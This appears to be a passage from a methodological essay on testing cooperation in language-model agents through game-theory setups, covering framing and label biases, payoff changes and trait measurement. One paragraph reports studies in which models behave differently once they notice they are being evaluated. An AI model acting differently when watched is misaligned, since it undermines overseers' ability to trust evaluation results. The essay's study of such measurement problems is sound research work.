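Presentation alone can greatly change how often a model cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reversed the order of the two actions without changing any words or payoffs. Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. But across three types of game, only 8 of 71 comparisons that presented the same information differently showed a significant effect.

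Not every study makes these checks. In its main experiment, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always called the options A and B and listed A first, which it acknowledges as an unresolved problem. Random labels like Affonso's keep a label bias from skewing the average, but researchers still have to report results for each version to reveal the bias. It's also best to keep a letter's meaning fixed within a game and swap it between games.

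In the gridworld, researchers can swap the colours of the tokens and the sides of the map where they appear. If the averages are still 80% and 35% after all these swaps, a preference for a label or position isn't the explanation.

### The model recognises a famous game or a test

A language model's training data probably contains the Prisoner's Dilemma much more often as a payoff table than as a gridworld. A model might therefore reproduce what it learned about the game when given the table, but work out what to do when placed in the gridworld.

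Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs of well-known games so that the usual behaviour was no longer the best choice. In one version of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating was better in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's score.

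In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which makes it worth refusing any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was closer to the one researchers usually report for people, about a third of the total, than to 40. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training had the correct threshold.

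A model can ignore the payoffs for reasons other than memorisation. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when it could have had 40, so it seems not to have responded to the incentives at all. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so frontier models may do much better.

Changing the payoffs is more informative than asking a model whether it knows the game. Bin Tareaf asked, and the answers predicted none of the behaviour. Researchers can also disguise the game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) called the options GREEN and BROWN to make the Prisoner's Dilemma harder to recognise. If a disguise changes the score but swapping the two colours doesn't, recognising the game is a better explanation than a preference for one colour.

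A model may also recognise that it is in a test without recognising the game. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli cites several studies in which models behaved differently when they noticed an evaluation. She thinks the risk is especially high in simulations that look nothing like a model's ordinary work. Researchers could put the same dilemma into a routine job, such as scheduling tasks on a shared server, and compare the results with those from a version in which the model is told it is in an experiment.

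### The disposition depends on the situation

A model can follow the same rule at both levels and get very different scores. For example, a model that cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects would score 74% with a matrix-game partner who cooperates in 80% of rounds, but 34% with a gridworld partner who cooperates in 30%.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained with collective rewards kept cooperating when the rules enforced it or when it brought a benefit within the episode. Cooperation declined during training when it depended on trust or brought no such benefit. The agents didn't express more self-interest in their reasoning. In a stag hunt, for example, one agent considered switching to hare because too few others had joined the previous hunt.

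A model could score high in a payoff table with an enforced agreement and low in a gridworld where cooperation relies on trust. To test whether enforcement explains the gap, researchers would run both levels with and without it. If enforcement raises cooperation by a similar amount in both, the original gap probably came from the difference in enforcement.

It's important to predict the effect in advance, because any two tests differ in some way, and "it depends on the situation" can explain any gap after the fact.

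### When agreement misleads

An agent can have the same cooperation rate in two tests even if it follows a different rule in each. A tit-for-tat player and a player who flips a coin both cooperate about 50% of the time against a partner who cooperates half the time. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, the tit-for-tat player cooperates about 90% of the time and the coin-flipper still cooperates about 50%.

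Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared language models with people. They recreated a large human experiment in which each player played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed set of neighbours in a network. After trying nine models, they continued with the version of Llama 4 whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data. Cooperation in its groups fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

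The model's agents resembled people much less at the individual level. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. After defecting, the agents on this grid also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

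Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model because its overall cooperation was similar to people's, so that similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Their study is also only indirect evidence about agreement between levels, because it compared people with a model at a single level of abstraction.

Models that contribute similar amounts on average can follow different rules, and this can seriously affect a group's results. In Huynh and colleagues' games between copies of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units per player and Qwen3-235B about 18. Gemini's groups reached the target every time, but Qwen's reached it in only 2% of games because most players gave nothing in the last round.

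Shared wording can also create a correlation between two tests. Suppose a preference for the letter A accounts for 80% of the variation in both scores, and the remaining variation is unrelated between the tests. The scores then correlate at 0.8 if A means "cooperate" in both tests, and at −0.8 if it means "cooperate" in one and "defect" in the other. If both tests use A equally often for each action, the correlation is zero.

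In Bin Tareaf's own study, showing every agent the same list nearly led to the false conclusion that agents in some models had no need to negotiate. Groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of ten names, and in several models they agreed from the very first interactions when they all saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of these models still settled on a common name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the study could detect agreement.

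### A general disposition behind noisy tests

Low agreement between levels doesn't rule out a general tendency to cooperate, because any single game may be a poor measure of it, just as one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. If individual tests correlate at 0.2 because they all partly measure that tendency, the average of ten tests would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of another ten. There is a precedent in humans, as people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others.

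Everitt and colleagues found that language models' goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks after accounting for ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of a model's performance improve when they include its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. Cooperation scores might likewise look more consistent after a correction for skill.

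However, noise can't explain large, repeatable differences, such as GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% cooperation when a business story became a story about friends. Averaging over many situations would hide that difference, and a company that wants to use the model in business negotiations needs to know about it.

Averaging can also strengthen a shared bias. In Meyer and colleagues' study, answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average when nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, but close to zero on balanced tests. Ten cooperation tests that all list the cooperative option first could therefore produce a very reliable score that mostly measures a preference for the first option.

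### If-then patterns as the real trait

A person can consistently be generous with friends and tough with competitors. A model's disposition may likewise be a set of rules, such as "cooperate if the partner cooperated" or "cooperate if the agreement is binding". If so, its overall cooperation rate mostly reflects how often each condition occurs in a test, and there is little reason to expect equal rates in a matrix game and a gridworld.

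Some of these patterns hold when the test changes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar they were to their partner could induce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The pattern was qualitatively the same when the prompt ranked the outcomes instead of stating payoffs, and when Gemini models spent more or less effort on reasoning. The wording still mattered, because a description that emphasised differences instead of similarities lowered cooperation.

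A long enough list of conditions can describe any behaviour. Six yes-or-no features of a situation produce 64 combinations, and a separate cooperation rate for each would fit the data perfectly without predicting anything new. The list could also include trivial conditions, such as whether the cooperative option is called A. A useful pattern has to involve a few meaningful conditions and hold in tests that the researchers didn't use to find it.

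A model's if-then rules can also be less stable than its average behaviour. When Huynh and colleagues reworded their prompt, Qwen3-235B's total contribution hardly changed, but the share of its players who followed its most striking rule, giving nothing in the last round, varied widely.

### Measuring the components

Tilli proposes that researchers stop treating play in simulated dilemmas as the main measure of cooperativeness. She argues that simple games are too far from real situations, while complex ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Current models also react strongly to framing and often pursue goals poorly. A model may therefore cooperate only because it failed to notice a chance to exploit its partner, and a developer could mistake that for evidence of safety.

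She suggests measuring more specific properties and, separately, studying how each affects the outcomes of interactions. Her list has five groups:

- **Motivation**, including altruism, spite and how much an agent values future rewards
- **Understanding of itself and others**, including whether it can judge who is trustworthy
- **Communication and commitments**, including whether it keeps promises at a cost
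- **Norms**, including whether it follows them and sanctions those who don't
- **Strategy**, including whether it looks for outcomes that benefit everyone and how easily others can exploit it

Measuring separate properties instead of one cooperation score could make a gap between levels easier to interpret. For example, a model that keeps promises even when doing so lowers its own payoff, but is bad at judging whom to trust, might cooperate reliably in a matrix game with a known partner and poorly in a gridworld full of strangers. Its cooperation score would look inconsistent, but the two properties would explain both results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly argues for a general set of propensities, because different ones matter in different situations.

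Tilli isn't sure how much the approach depends on choosing and defining the properties correctly. If researchers overlook an important one, their analysis may be invalid. She therefore still sees a role for simulated dilemmas in checking whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

The components also need convergent validity. A model might keep its promises in a payoff table but break them in a story, and researchers would then have to explain the gap with the same tests of incentives, skill, format, recognition and situation. Measuring narrower traits is not necessarily more accurate. The personality traits in Meyer and colleagues' study were also components of a broader profile, and response bias accounted for most of the differences between models on those traits.
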